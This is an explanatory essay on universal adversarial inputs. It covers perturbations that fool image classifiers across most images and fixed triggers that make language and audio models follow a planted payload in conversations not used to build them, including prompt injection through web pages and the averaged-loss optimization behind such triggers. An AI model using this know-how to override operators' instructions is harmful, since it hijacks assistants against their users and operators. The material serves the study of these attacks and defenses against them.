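# Why one adversarial input can work across unseen conversations, and what that means for defenses

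## What does it mean for one input to work in every conversation?

An adversarial input is a text, image or sound built to make a machine-learning model produce an output its operators do not want. Many such inputs are made for one known picture or conversation, and the maker adjusts them until they succeed there. A universal input stays fixed and succeeds in most contexts of some population, including contexts its maker did not use to build it. The context is everything else the model processes, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, earlier turns and any other data. Researchers have built universal inputs for image classifiers, chatbots and assistants that accept speech. For example, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary recordings so that voice models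 mostly did what an attacker wanted, whatever the user had asked. No experiment can cover every conversation, so the claim that an input "works in every conversation" needs a more precise meaning.

### Adversarial examples and perturbations

The study of adversarial inputs began with image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs made by applying small but intentionally worst-case changes to ordinary data, so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The change is called a perturbation. If x is the list of pixel values in a picture and δ is a list of changes, one for each value, the classifier receives x + δ.

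A limit on δ keeps the change small. A common choice is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means no single value may change by more than ε. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) set ε at 10/255, or ten steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image.

"Worst-case" is the most important part of the definition, because random noise does far less damage. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on the subject, reports that classifiers still recognized half of the handwritten digits distorted by random noise, even though people could hardly read them, but none of the adversarial ones.

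An attacker usually needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights, to find a worst-case change. The attacker defines a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a chosen one, and uses the weights to compute its gradient. The gradient shows whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to lower the loss, trims the perturbation back to the permitted size, and repeats.

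### How text, images and sounds reach a language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₘ after an input X is therefore a product:

p(y₁ … yₘ | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | X, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | X, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

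An attacker who wants a particular answer tries to choose the part of X under their control so that this product is large.

The model receives a conversation as one long sequence. A chat template arranges the sequence and marks each passage with its role. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user role holds what the user types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Web pages and documents that the user asks about also become part of this sequence.

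The markers separate the roles imperfectly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models identify a passage's role by its style as well as its markers. He reports that average attack success fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers reworded text to look less like a given role's format, although a human reader would find the two versions equivalent.

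A model passes information between tokens through an operation called attention. At each step it computes a weight for every earlier token, which determines how much that token contributes to the next prediction. An input's attention share is the fraction of the total weight that goes to its tokens. Since the weights add up to one, a larger share for an adversarial input leaves a smaller share for its context.

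A separate network, called an encoder, turns pixels or a sound wave into lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens inside the model. Chen and colleagues distinguish audio-language models that take in these numbers directly, models that first replace each stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and hybrids of the two. The language model then processes text, images and sound in one sequence.

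How an attacker can use the gradient depends on whether the input is an image, audio or text. Pixel values and sound samples can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can use the gradient fairly directly to improve the input. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker who works in text has to use the gradient as a rough guide to promising replacements and then try them out, as *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024) explains.

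### Who controls which part of the input

Two kinds of attack on language models differ in the attacker's position. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who wants the model to answer a request that its training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection the attacker is a third party, who hides instructions in data that the model processes for somebody else. The author of a web page controls the text of that page, but neither the question that a visitor will put to an assistant about it nor the system prompt of that assistant. Liang and colleagues write the model's input as

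X = X_prefix ⊕ X_adv ⊕ X_suffix

where ⊕ joins pieces of text and the attacker chooses only the middle piece.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained, and research papers don't use the terms consistently either. Chen and colleagues count jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and call attacks by a third party "indirect". How much an attacker needs a universal input depends on how much control they have over the input. A jailbreaker writes the conversation, sees each refusal and can try something else. A universal input is convenient for them because it saves work and other people can copy it. An attacker who plants text in a web page, however, must finish writing it before the conversation begins. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) therefore assumes that the attacker knows neither the target application's task nor how it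 will insert the planted text into its prompt. An input that works only in known contexts is nearly useless to such an attacker.

Pasquini and colleagues also divide the planted text into two parts. The payload is the instruction the attacker wants carried out. The trigger is the added text that makes the model act on the payload instead of treating it as material to translate or summarize. In the attack of Liang and colleagues, the payload is the exact output the attacker wants, with part of the trigger on either side. The attacker can then reuse the same trigger with different payloads.

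### Three kinds of generality

An input may generalize across contexts, payloads or models, and one kind of generalization does not guarantee the others. An input generalizes across contexts if it works regardless of what surrounds it. A trigger generalizes across payloads if it activates instructions that the attacker did not use to build it. An input generalizes across models if it works on a model other than the one the attacker used to build it.

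An input can have one of these properties without the others. An image that makes a model recommend the same product in every chat generalizes across contexts, but it carries only one fixed payload. A trigger could activate any payload, but only inside one prompt template. Either might not work on a second model. Liang and colleagues built a separate trigger for each of the two models they attacked and treated transfer to related models as a separate question.

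The word "universal" often causes confusion because papers use it differently. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used it for one small change that makes a classifier err on most images, and used "doubly universal" for changes that also worked on other networks. For Pasquini and colleagues, a universal trigger is one that works for any prompt and any payload. Liang and colleagues use "universal" only for payloads, and write "context independence" where others would say universality. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public attack competition, defines a universal attack as a cluster of nearly identical strings that work across models and behaviors. Success rates from these works may therefore measure quite different achievements. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by writing "cross-sample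 universality" and "cross-model transferability".

### The order of the quantifiers

Let S(x, c) equal 1 if input x succeeds in context c, and 0 if it fails. "For every context there is an input that succeeds" is then

∀c ∃x : S(x, c) = 1

and "there is one input that succeeds in every context" is

∃x ∀c : S(x, c) = 1

The two formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers. In ∀c ∃x, the attacker sees the context before choosing an input and can choose a different one for each context, so each choice is a context-specific input. In ∃x ∀c, the attacker must choose one input before seeing any context. An input that meets the second condition also meets the first, because the attacker can use it in every context. The converse is false. If x₁ succeeds only in c₁ and x₂ only in c₂, each context has an input that works, but neither input works in both.

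The same holds for success rates. Suppose an attacker can choose among three inputs, and two contexts, A and B, are equally common. Input x₁ succeeds with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, x₂ succeeds with probability 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, and x₃ succeeds with probability 0.6 in both. An attacker who sees the context first picks x₁ in A and x₂ in B, and succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who must choose before seeing the context does best with x₃, which succeeds 60% of the time, even though it is not the best choice in either context.

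Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove the general relation for image classifiers. If L is the loss that the attacker wants to drive up, E the average over images and S the set of permitted perturbations, then

max over ξ in S of E[L(x + ξ)] ≤ E[max over ξ in S of L(x + ξ)]

The left side of the inequality uses one perturbation ξ for all images, while the right side allows a different one for each. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image can still use the best shared one every time, and so can do at least as well. Mummadi and colleagues also place intermediate cases between the two sides. If the attacker must use one perturbation for each pair of images, the attainable loss is at most that of the fully tailored attack. With one for every four images, it is at most that of the pairs, and so on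 down to a single perturbation for all. Universality is therefore the strictest case of a constraint that tightens as more images must share a perturbation. The inequality does not establish how large the gap between the two sides is, and for a given model it could be small.

A universal input also takes more computation to find. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, point out that the attacker has to maximize an average over the whole data distribution, which is harder to compute, even approximately, than maximizing the loss on one image. The same problem arises with language models. *SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks through the tools that AI agents use, starts with triggers that are each built for one context and notes that they may not generalize well to others. Its method therefore goes through the trigger position by position,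 picking tokens from these local triggers to assemble a single one that scores well on average. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that once a universal perturbation exists, applying it to a new image takes one addition and no further optimization.

### Minimizing an average

Taken literally, ∃x ∀c requires one input x to succeed in every context c, and nobody can list all those contexts. Pasquini and colleagues still state their ideal in this form: for all payloads and all prompts, the model's answer to a prompt that contains the trigger and payload should be equivalent to its answer to the payload alone. They then replace this condition with an average. The strict condition is either met or not met, so it provides no useful gradient, whereas the probability of the wanted answer varies smoothly.

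In general form the attacker takes a sample of contexts c₁, …, cₙ and looks for

x* = argmin over x in A of (1/n) Σᵢ L(x, cᵢ)

where A is the set of permitted inputs, such as perturbations below a certain size or token sequences below a certain length. For a language model, L(x, cᵢ) is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the wanted output when x stands in context cᵢ. It is near zero when that output is almost certain and large when it is unlikely. The attacks of Chen and colleagues on sound and of Liang and colleagues on text minimize losses of this form. Attacks on classifiers often reverse the sign and maximize the average loss on the correct label.

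This is almost the formula for training a model. Zhang and colleagues compare the two. In ordinary training, the examples are fixed, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average loss (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) over inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The attacker freezes θ and adjusts the adversarial input, so the input takes the place of the parameters and the contexts take the place of the training examples.

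The formula carries a risk of overfitting, because an input may exploit peculiarities of the sampled contexts and fail elsewhere. *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that perturbations from earlier methods usually did not achieve high success rates on unseen images when the attacker had only a few images to build on. With larger samples, the drop in success on unseen images can be negligible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to build a perturbation for one network, and it fooled the network on 93.1% of those images and 93.3% of 50,000 others.

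Averaging the loss can also lead the search to a weak perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues describe how the images in a sample call for conflicting changes to a shared perturbation. If the attacker maximizes a loss with no upper limit, a few extremely confident errors can raise the average more than a larger number of modest ones, so the perturbation may leave many images correctly classified. The researchers cap the loss on each image to prevent this. The problem is smaller for an attacker who minimizes the loss on a wanted output, because the loss in each context cannot fall below zero. Even then, the average loss is only a proxy for the share of contexts in which the attack succeeds, so an experimenter has to measure that share separately.

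### What success on unseen contexts supports

The count should include only contexts that had no influence on the input. Liang and colleagues split their data into 5,000 cases for optimizing the trigger, 1,600 for choosing among candidates and 800 for the final test. Pasquini and colleagues tested on 100 prompts and payloads that they had not used to optimize the input or to decide when to stop optimizing.

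Studies also differ in what they count as success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count any change of label. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, use a stricter test and count only changes to one label chosen in advance. The criterion also affects success rates for text. One trigger from Liang and colleagues succeeded in 67.8% of test cases when the output had to match the target text exactly, and in 75.0% when a nearly identical beginning was enough.

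Now suppose that an input succeeds in 90 of 100 unseen contexts. The estimated success rate is p̂ = 0.9, but a different draw of 100 contexts would probably have given a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, turns the count into a range for the true rate:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 100 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, this gives 0.8256 to 0.9448, or about 83% to 94%. The 95% means that if one repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

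The better-known formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 84% to 96% and is somewhat too optimistic at this sample size. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at n = 100. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that the Wilson interval contains the true value 94.6% of the time for 100 items. The two methods differ most clearly after a perfect score. With 100 successes in 100 contexts, the better-known formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean failure is impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from about 96% to 100%.

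Both formulas assume that the contexts are independent draws, but Bowyer and colleagues warn that test items from the same source often are not independent. Suppose the 100 contexts are ten conversations, each in ten slightly different wordings, and the input always works on either all the wordings of a conversation or none. The experiment then contains only ten independent observations. If the input works on nine of the ten conversations, the Wilson interval is about 60% to 98%, far wider than it would be for 90 successes in 100 independent contexts. The interval also applies to only one input. To learn how often an attack method produces a good universal input, an experimenter would have to build several inputs with that method and test each one.

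However large the sample, the interval holds only for the population from which the contexts came, and in practice somebody has to write or generate that population. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of adversarial images in long chats, uses three lists of chatbot-generated prompts, with questions about budgeting apps, slow Wi-Fi and how to cook a steak. Success on these prompts is good evidence that an attack works on similar everyday questions, but much weaker evidence that it works in a long legal consultation or on an agent in the middle of a programming task.

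"Every conversation" is therefore shorthand for "most of a tested population", and even "most" has no agreed threshold. Park and colleagues note that no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from others. This matters for context-dependent defenses, whose effect depends on the surrounding context because they add to it, hide part of it or compare the model's behavior with it. If a defense lengthens the system prompt, the attacker's input is now in a new context, and if the tested population contained nothing similar, we don't know whether the input will still work. An attacker who knows about the defense can design an adaptive attack, one that uses this knowledge, by including defended conversations in the sample used for the average.

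## Why can one small change fool an image classifier on most images?

Image classifiers are the simplest setting for studying universal inputs because the context is a single picture and the output is a single label. Researchers first found universal perturbations in these classifiers and have since proposed several explanations, most of which they have tested.

### The discovery of universal perturbations

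Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented the first universal perturbations in 2017. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation δ of zero and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current δ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across the decision boundary, the surface that separates images with one label from images with another. It adds this change to δ and trims the sum if it exceeds the permitted size. It repeats this process over the sample until δ fools enough of the images.

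The researchers tried two size limits. Under one, no pixel value could change by more than 10 on the 255-step scale. The other capped the length of δ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, at 2,000, or about 4% of the length of an average image. Either way, people could hardly see the change. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, here among 50,000 images that played no part in building δ:

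| Network | No pixel value changes by more than 10 | Length at most 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Size alone doesn't explain these rates. On CaffeNet, a random vector of length 2,000 fooled only 10% of the images.

All six networks are now old, but later experiments on similar designs found the same weakness. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) attacked seven classifiers with the harder aim of forcing one label chosen in advance. Before they applied their defense, the attack succeeded on 79% of images on average.

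The original experiments produced other findings that need explaining. A perturbation computed from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images, even though the sample could include at most half of the network's 1,000 classes. Shuffling the sample produced a different universal perturbation each time, and any two were nearly perpendicular.

Finally, the fooled images received only a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that GoogLeNet most often gave to each class's images after the perturbation. The classes fell into separate groups, and nearly all the classes in a group led to the same label. The algorithm isn't designed to produce such dominant labels. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, but did not test this.

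### A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

A linear classifier shows how a tiny change can have the same large effect on every image. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 numbers, and the classifier multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results to get a score. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

The attacker lowers each input by 0.02 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.02 where the weight is negative. Each input then contributes −0.0002 to the change in the score, and together they contribute

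10,000 × 0.01 × (−0.02) = −2.0

In general, adding δ to a picture x changes the score from w·x to w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ. The shift w·δ does not depend on x, so it is the same for every picture. With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves with changes of the same size.

A cat picture with a score of 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the classifier calls it a dog. A dog picture with a score of −1.5 drops to −3.5 and is still called a dog. Reversing every sign in δ would change dog labels to cat and leave cat labels unchanged. One fixed vector can therefore flip only one of the two classes, which is at most half of the pictures if the classes are equally common. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) makes this point and distinguishes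 a universal vector, which the attacker must add unchanged to every image, from a universal direction, which the attacker may add to some images and subtract from others.

Real fooling rates can exceed 90% because the networks in the table have 1,000 classes rather than two. Suppose each class has its own 10,000 weights of size 0.01, with unrelated patterns of signs, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A perturbation that matches the signs of one class raises that class's score by 2.0 and moves each of the others by only about 0.02. Any picture in which that class was clearly less than 2.0 below the highest score now gets its label. The only pictures that cannot change are those that already had that label, or one in 1,000 if the classes are equally common. Pushing scores in only one direction therefore barely limits the fooling rate, whereas it halves the rate on a two-class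 model. The fooled pictures all end up with the same label. If δ partly matches the weights of several classes, each fooled picture gets the label of whichever of these classes scores highest, so several dominant labels appear.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to roughly linear behavior of this kind. But a deep network's gradient changes from one image to the next, unlike the weights of a linear classifier, which are the same for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one random image fooled far fewer other images than a universal perturbation of similar length did. So an explanation for deep networks has to identify something that stays the same across images.

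### The shape of the decision boundary

One possible explanation is that the decision boundary may have related orientations near different images. The smallest change that alters an image's label leads straight to the nearest point of the boundary and meets it at a right angle, so it is called a normal. If the normals around different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that fools a typical image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that length at roughly 20,000, ten times the length they needed.

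They therefore collected the normals for many images on CaffeNet and computed the singular values of the collection, which measure how much of it lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The values fell much faster than those of random vectors, so most normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images. To test this, they drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 directions with the largest singular values. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

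In their later analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Measure all lengths in units of the distance from an image to the boundary, and assume for simplicity that this distance is the same for every image. Suppose that nearly every r(x) has at least a fraction 1 − γ of its length inside one subspace of m dimensions, and that the boundary near each image is no farther away than a flat one would be. Then there is a vector of length at most

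√(e·m) / (τ(1 − γ)), with e ≈ 2.718,

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − τ of images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. The factor √m arises because a random unit vector in m dimensions has a component of only about 1/√m along any particular direction. To travel one unit along r(x), it has to be about √m units long. In the full space of images the factor would be the square root of the number of pixel values, which is much larger.

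The flat theorem is weak, though. With m = 100, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0, it guarantees only a vector 165 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and its assumption about the boundary must hold that far out. It also allows the vector to be added to some images and subtracted from others, while a real universal perturbation is added to every image. The researchers conclude that the theorem doesn't explain how vulnerable deep networks are.

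They found that the curvature of the boundary explains this better. Suppose an image lies one unit from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a step parallel to it never reaches it. If the boundary bends around the image like a circle of radius R, the image lies R − 1 units from the center, and a sideways step of √(R² − (R − 1)²) = √(2R − 1) units reaches the boundary. For R = 13 that is 5 units, and a step of 5 units in the opposite direction also reaches it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to match the normal of each image or choose the right sign, as long as the boundaries around most images bend inward along the same directions.

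The second theorem has three conditions:

- Near almost every image, the boundary lies at least as close as a quadratic surface, which is the simplest kind of curved one.
- One subspace of m dimensions serves for almost all images.
- If one draws a random direction from this subspace, then with probability at least 1 − β the boundary bends toward the image with a strength of at least κ, measured in the plane that contains both the direction and r(x).

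Under these conditions some fixed vector of length at most

√(2 ln(2/τ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − τ − β of images, with no choice of sign. For m = 100, τ = 0.1 and an illustrative κ of 0.04, the bound is about 11, where the flat theorem gave 165.

To test the conditions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet, a small network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. From 100 images, they computed the directions in which the boundary curved most strongly on average. The boundary also curved inward along these directions around images they had not used. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to achieve a similar rate. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. Because a subspace contains many nearly perpendicular vectors,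 the result also explains why shuffling the sample gave such different perturbations.

This is the most convincing test of the geometric explanations, because the researchers derived the recipe from the theorem and it worked without further optimization. But the test covers only a small network. For CaffeNet, they checked the reverse, that perturbations from the original algorithm point in directions where the boundary is strongly curved, while it is nearly flat in random directions. The theorem also assumes the shared curvature and doesn't explain its origin.

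In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) studied how the curved directions affect the network's output, computing them separately for the boundary between each class and all the others. When they moved images forward or backward along the most positively curved direction for a class, the score of that class rose for most of them. One such direction for "frog" is a pattern of diamond stripes, and the network classifies a deer with faint diamond stripes as a frog. Moving images along negatively curved directions pushed them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions had almost no effect.

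The score curves for different images also had nearly the same shape, shifted up or down. The score of a class is therefore approximately a sum,

F(x) ≈ G(component of x along the pattern) + H(everything else in x),

so the pattern adds about the same amount whatever else the picture contains. This is the property that made the linear example work, except that G can be a curve. It also accounts for dominant labels, since each direction belongs to a class.

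Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along the most curved directions. In many cases, relatively few directions were enough for the network to classify almost as well as before. The network is thus vulnerable along the same directions it uses to recognize objects, and suppressing its response to them would make it less accurate.

### Directions that disturb a hidden layer

A universal perturbation can also be found without any reference to labels or boundaries. A deep network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For a small perturbation, the change in layer i is approximately

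fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x)δ

where the Jacobian Jᵢ(x) is a table of how strongly each number in the layer responds to each pixel value. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the one δ of a given size that makes Jᵢ(x)δ as large as possible in total over a small batch of images. The solution is a leading singular vector of the Jacobians stacked on top of each other. Their guess was that a large disturbance inside the network would usually end in a different label.

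Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 images, with the same limit of 10 per pixel value, and reached fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50 across 50,000 images. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. The method is weaker than the original algorithm at its best but needs far fewer images, which suggests that a layer's most sensitive directions depend little on the image. The best perturbations came from layers near the input and looked like dense patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that because early layers detect edges in every picture, adding many false edges disrupts them all.

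The size of the disturbance in a hidden layer doesn't fully explain how often the label changes. On VGG-19, the perturbation that fooled the network on 60% of images came from a layer with a singular value of 785, while one from a later layer with a value of 3,064 fooled it on only 52%. This may be partly because layers work with numbers of different sizes, so their singular values aren't directly comparable. A large disturbance can also go in a direction that has little effect on later layers. The method also doesn't predict which label an image will receive, so it doesn't explain why some labels dominate.

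### The perturbation as a feature

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) treated the image as noise on top of the perturbation, the reverse of the usual view. (This is not the Zhang group that wrote about dynamic maximin optimization.) They gave the classifier an image alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and compared the full lists of class scores. If the scores for the sum correlate strongly with those for one component, that component dominates.

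They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary images added together. In 445 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the label of one of the two images, and in 96% of those, that image's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's scores. They then added a universal perturbation, designed to produce the label "sea lion", to an image. The classifier's scores for the sum closely matched its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the image alone. They describe the perturbation as containing the dominant feature and the image as behaving like noise. A perturbation tailored to a single image gave the opposite result. On its own it resembled noise to the classifier, and it had its effect only in combination with that image.

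An attacker can build the perturbation on unrelated images, as one would expect if the images act only as noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues did this with photographs from other collections. On VGG-16, a perturbation built on pictures of scenery and places forced the chosen label on 73% of the test images on average, only slightly less than one built on the classifier's own training images. White images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds. Calling the images "noise" is therefore an exaggeration, because the perturbation has to overcome the kinds of patterns that real photographs contain.

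More recently, Sun and colleagues traced this dominance through the layers by computing the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few units account for most of the activity. In shallow layers, perturbed and clean images had similar entropy. In deep layers, the entropy of perturbed images fell well below that of clean ones and came close to that of the perturbation alone. The researchers infer that a few features from the perturbation dominate. The results are consistent with this but do not prove it, because entropy measures how concentrated the activity is, not which features cause it.

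These results mainly concern perturbations designed to produce a chosen label. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found weaker dominance when the perturbation only had to cause any error, and after Khrulkov and Oseledets's attacks, the label the classifier chose usually had a low probability. One perturbation can evidently fool a classifier on most images either by supplying strong evidence for another class or by damaging the evidence for the right one.

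In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that are faint to people but help a network predict the correct label, and that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they perturbed each training image toward a randomly chosen class and relabeled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images could still recognize unaltered ones, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes.

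Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on a task with ten classes. After training with perturbations tailored to each image, the new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly. With universal perturbations, accuracy was 23.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing. When each perturbation was shared by two images, accuracy was 57.1%, and when it was shared by sixteen, accuracy was 34.3%. Universal perturbations thus contain some of these useful non-robust features, but far fewer than tailored ones.

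Universal perturbations also look different from tailored ones. When Park and colleagues magnified them, they could see parts of birds, cats' heads and the outlines of cars, and the patches that looked most like the target class were also the most effective on their own. A universal perturbation still had some effect after they shifted it sideways, whereas tailored ones did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Perturbations that must work on many images apparently end up with crude, recognizable patterns that the network responds to almost anywhere. Such a pattern can dominate one network's scores even if another network would learn little about real birds from it.

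The feature explanation accounts well for the dominant labels and for the success on unrelated photographs. It does not explain why a network weights a faint pattern so heavily that a whole photograph cannot outweigh it. Its proponents also disagree with the geometric school about curvature, because Zhang, Benz and colleagues note that their method does not use it. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because Jetley and colleagues found that the curved directions are features of particular classes, and also obtained much the same ranking of useful directions from the singular vectors of a collection of tailored perturbations. In all four explanations, then, a network responds in the same way to the same few patterns around most images. The explanations differ in the point between the pixels and the label at which this response is described.

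### Why training produces shared weaknesses

Mathematicians have proved that ordinary training leads to universal perturbations in a simple kind of network. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that in certain two-layer networks, the same small perturbation works on every training example. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples.

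The data consist of k clusters of points in d dimensions. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the cluster centers are nearly perpendicular to each other. Training continues until the network fits all the data. With high probability, the network then classifies new points correctly, but a single vector z flips nearly all of them if the attacker subtracts it from points of one class and adds it to points of the other. This vector is a multiple of the sum of all cluster centers, each with a plus or minus sign for its class. Its length is at most √(d/k), up to a constant factor, provided that both classes have a fair share of the clusters. The clusters are about √d apart, so the perturbation gets smaller relative to that distance as the number of clusters grows.

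Frei and colleagues also construct a robust network for the same data, in which each cluster activates only its own unit. To flip a point, an attacker has to overcome that unit, which takes a change of more than √d/8. Training instead produces a network that is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once, so an attacker can take a small step along each of them and the effects add up, as the 10,000 tiny changes did in the linear example. As in that example, one fixed vector flips only one of the two classes. The theorem is strong evidence that universal weaknesses can arise from training itself, even when a robust network exists. But photographs do not form neat perpendicular clusters, and practical classifiers have many more than two layers.

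Universal perturbations may also come from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be perpendicular. If three concept directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, adding one unit of the first changes the reading for each of the others by −0.5, whatever else is present. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that such interference is enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and an image classifier, ResNet18, which suggest that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Both papers are about adversarial examples in general. Applying their results to universal perturbations is an extrapolation, but a plausible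 one, because the angles between concept directions depend on the network's weights and not on the picture.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a subspace from the network's structure and removes the part of each adversarial perturbation that lies in it. This lowered the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 25.4%. This confirms that adversarial perturbations occupy few dimensions. But the method computes a new subspace for each input, so it doesn't show that different images share one. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found 50 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions for each of 100 test images, so a defender probably couldn't solve the problem by blocking a handful of directions.

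### Which explanations could apply to generative models

The explanations based on normals and curvature need a decision boundary. A language model has one at each step, because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary much as a classifier chooses a label. But a 50-token answer involves 50 such choices, each of which depends on the tokens before it. A researcher could instead sort whole answers into two classes, such as refusals and compliant answers, and study the boundary between them. The theorems might then apply to image and sound inputs, which can change by small amounts, but they do not apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete. The dominant labels also have no obvious counterpart in free text.

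The singular-vector method carries over more easily to language models that take images or audio. It needs only a layer whose output changes smoothly with the pixels or sound samples, and the encoders in these models have such layers. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) already uses singular values at intermediate layers to analyze models that process images and text. As with classifiers, a large disturbance at an intermediate layer would not determine what the model writes.

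Features and superposition depend on how a network represents its input, so they could apply to any of these models, including those that read only text. One could also adapt the correlation test of Zhang, Benz and colleagues to a language model by comparing its next-token scores for the adversarial input alone, the context alone and both together. The analogy is limited, however, because a classifier's perturbation is added to the picture itself and, in the linear case, has the same effect on every picture. A language model receives the adversarial input next to its context, and the attention it gives to that input can vary with the rest of the conversation.

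## Can a fixed piece of text override prompts it has never seen?

Researchers have found short fixed texts that override prompts not used to build them. The adversarial text is added alongside the prompt, so the model still receives the operator's instructions and the user's question in full and could in principle follow them. Success rates on unseen prompts range from about 25% to 98%, and much of that spread seems to come from how strictly researchers counted success and how much they let the prompts vary.

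### The first universal triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for short token sequences that push a model toward a chosen output when attached to any input from a dataset. The researchers minimized the average loss over a sample of inputs and tried the method on three kinds of model.

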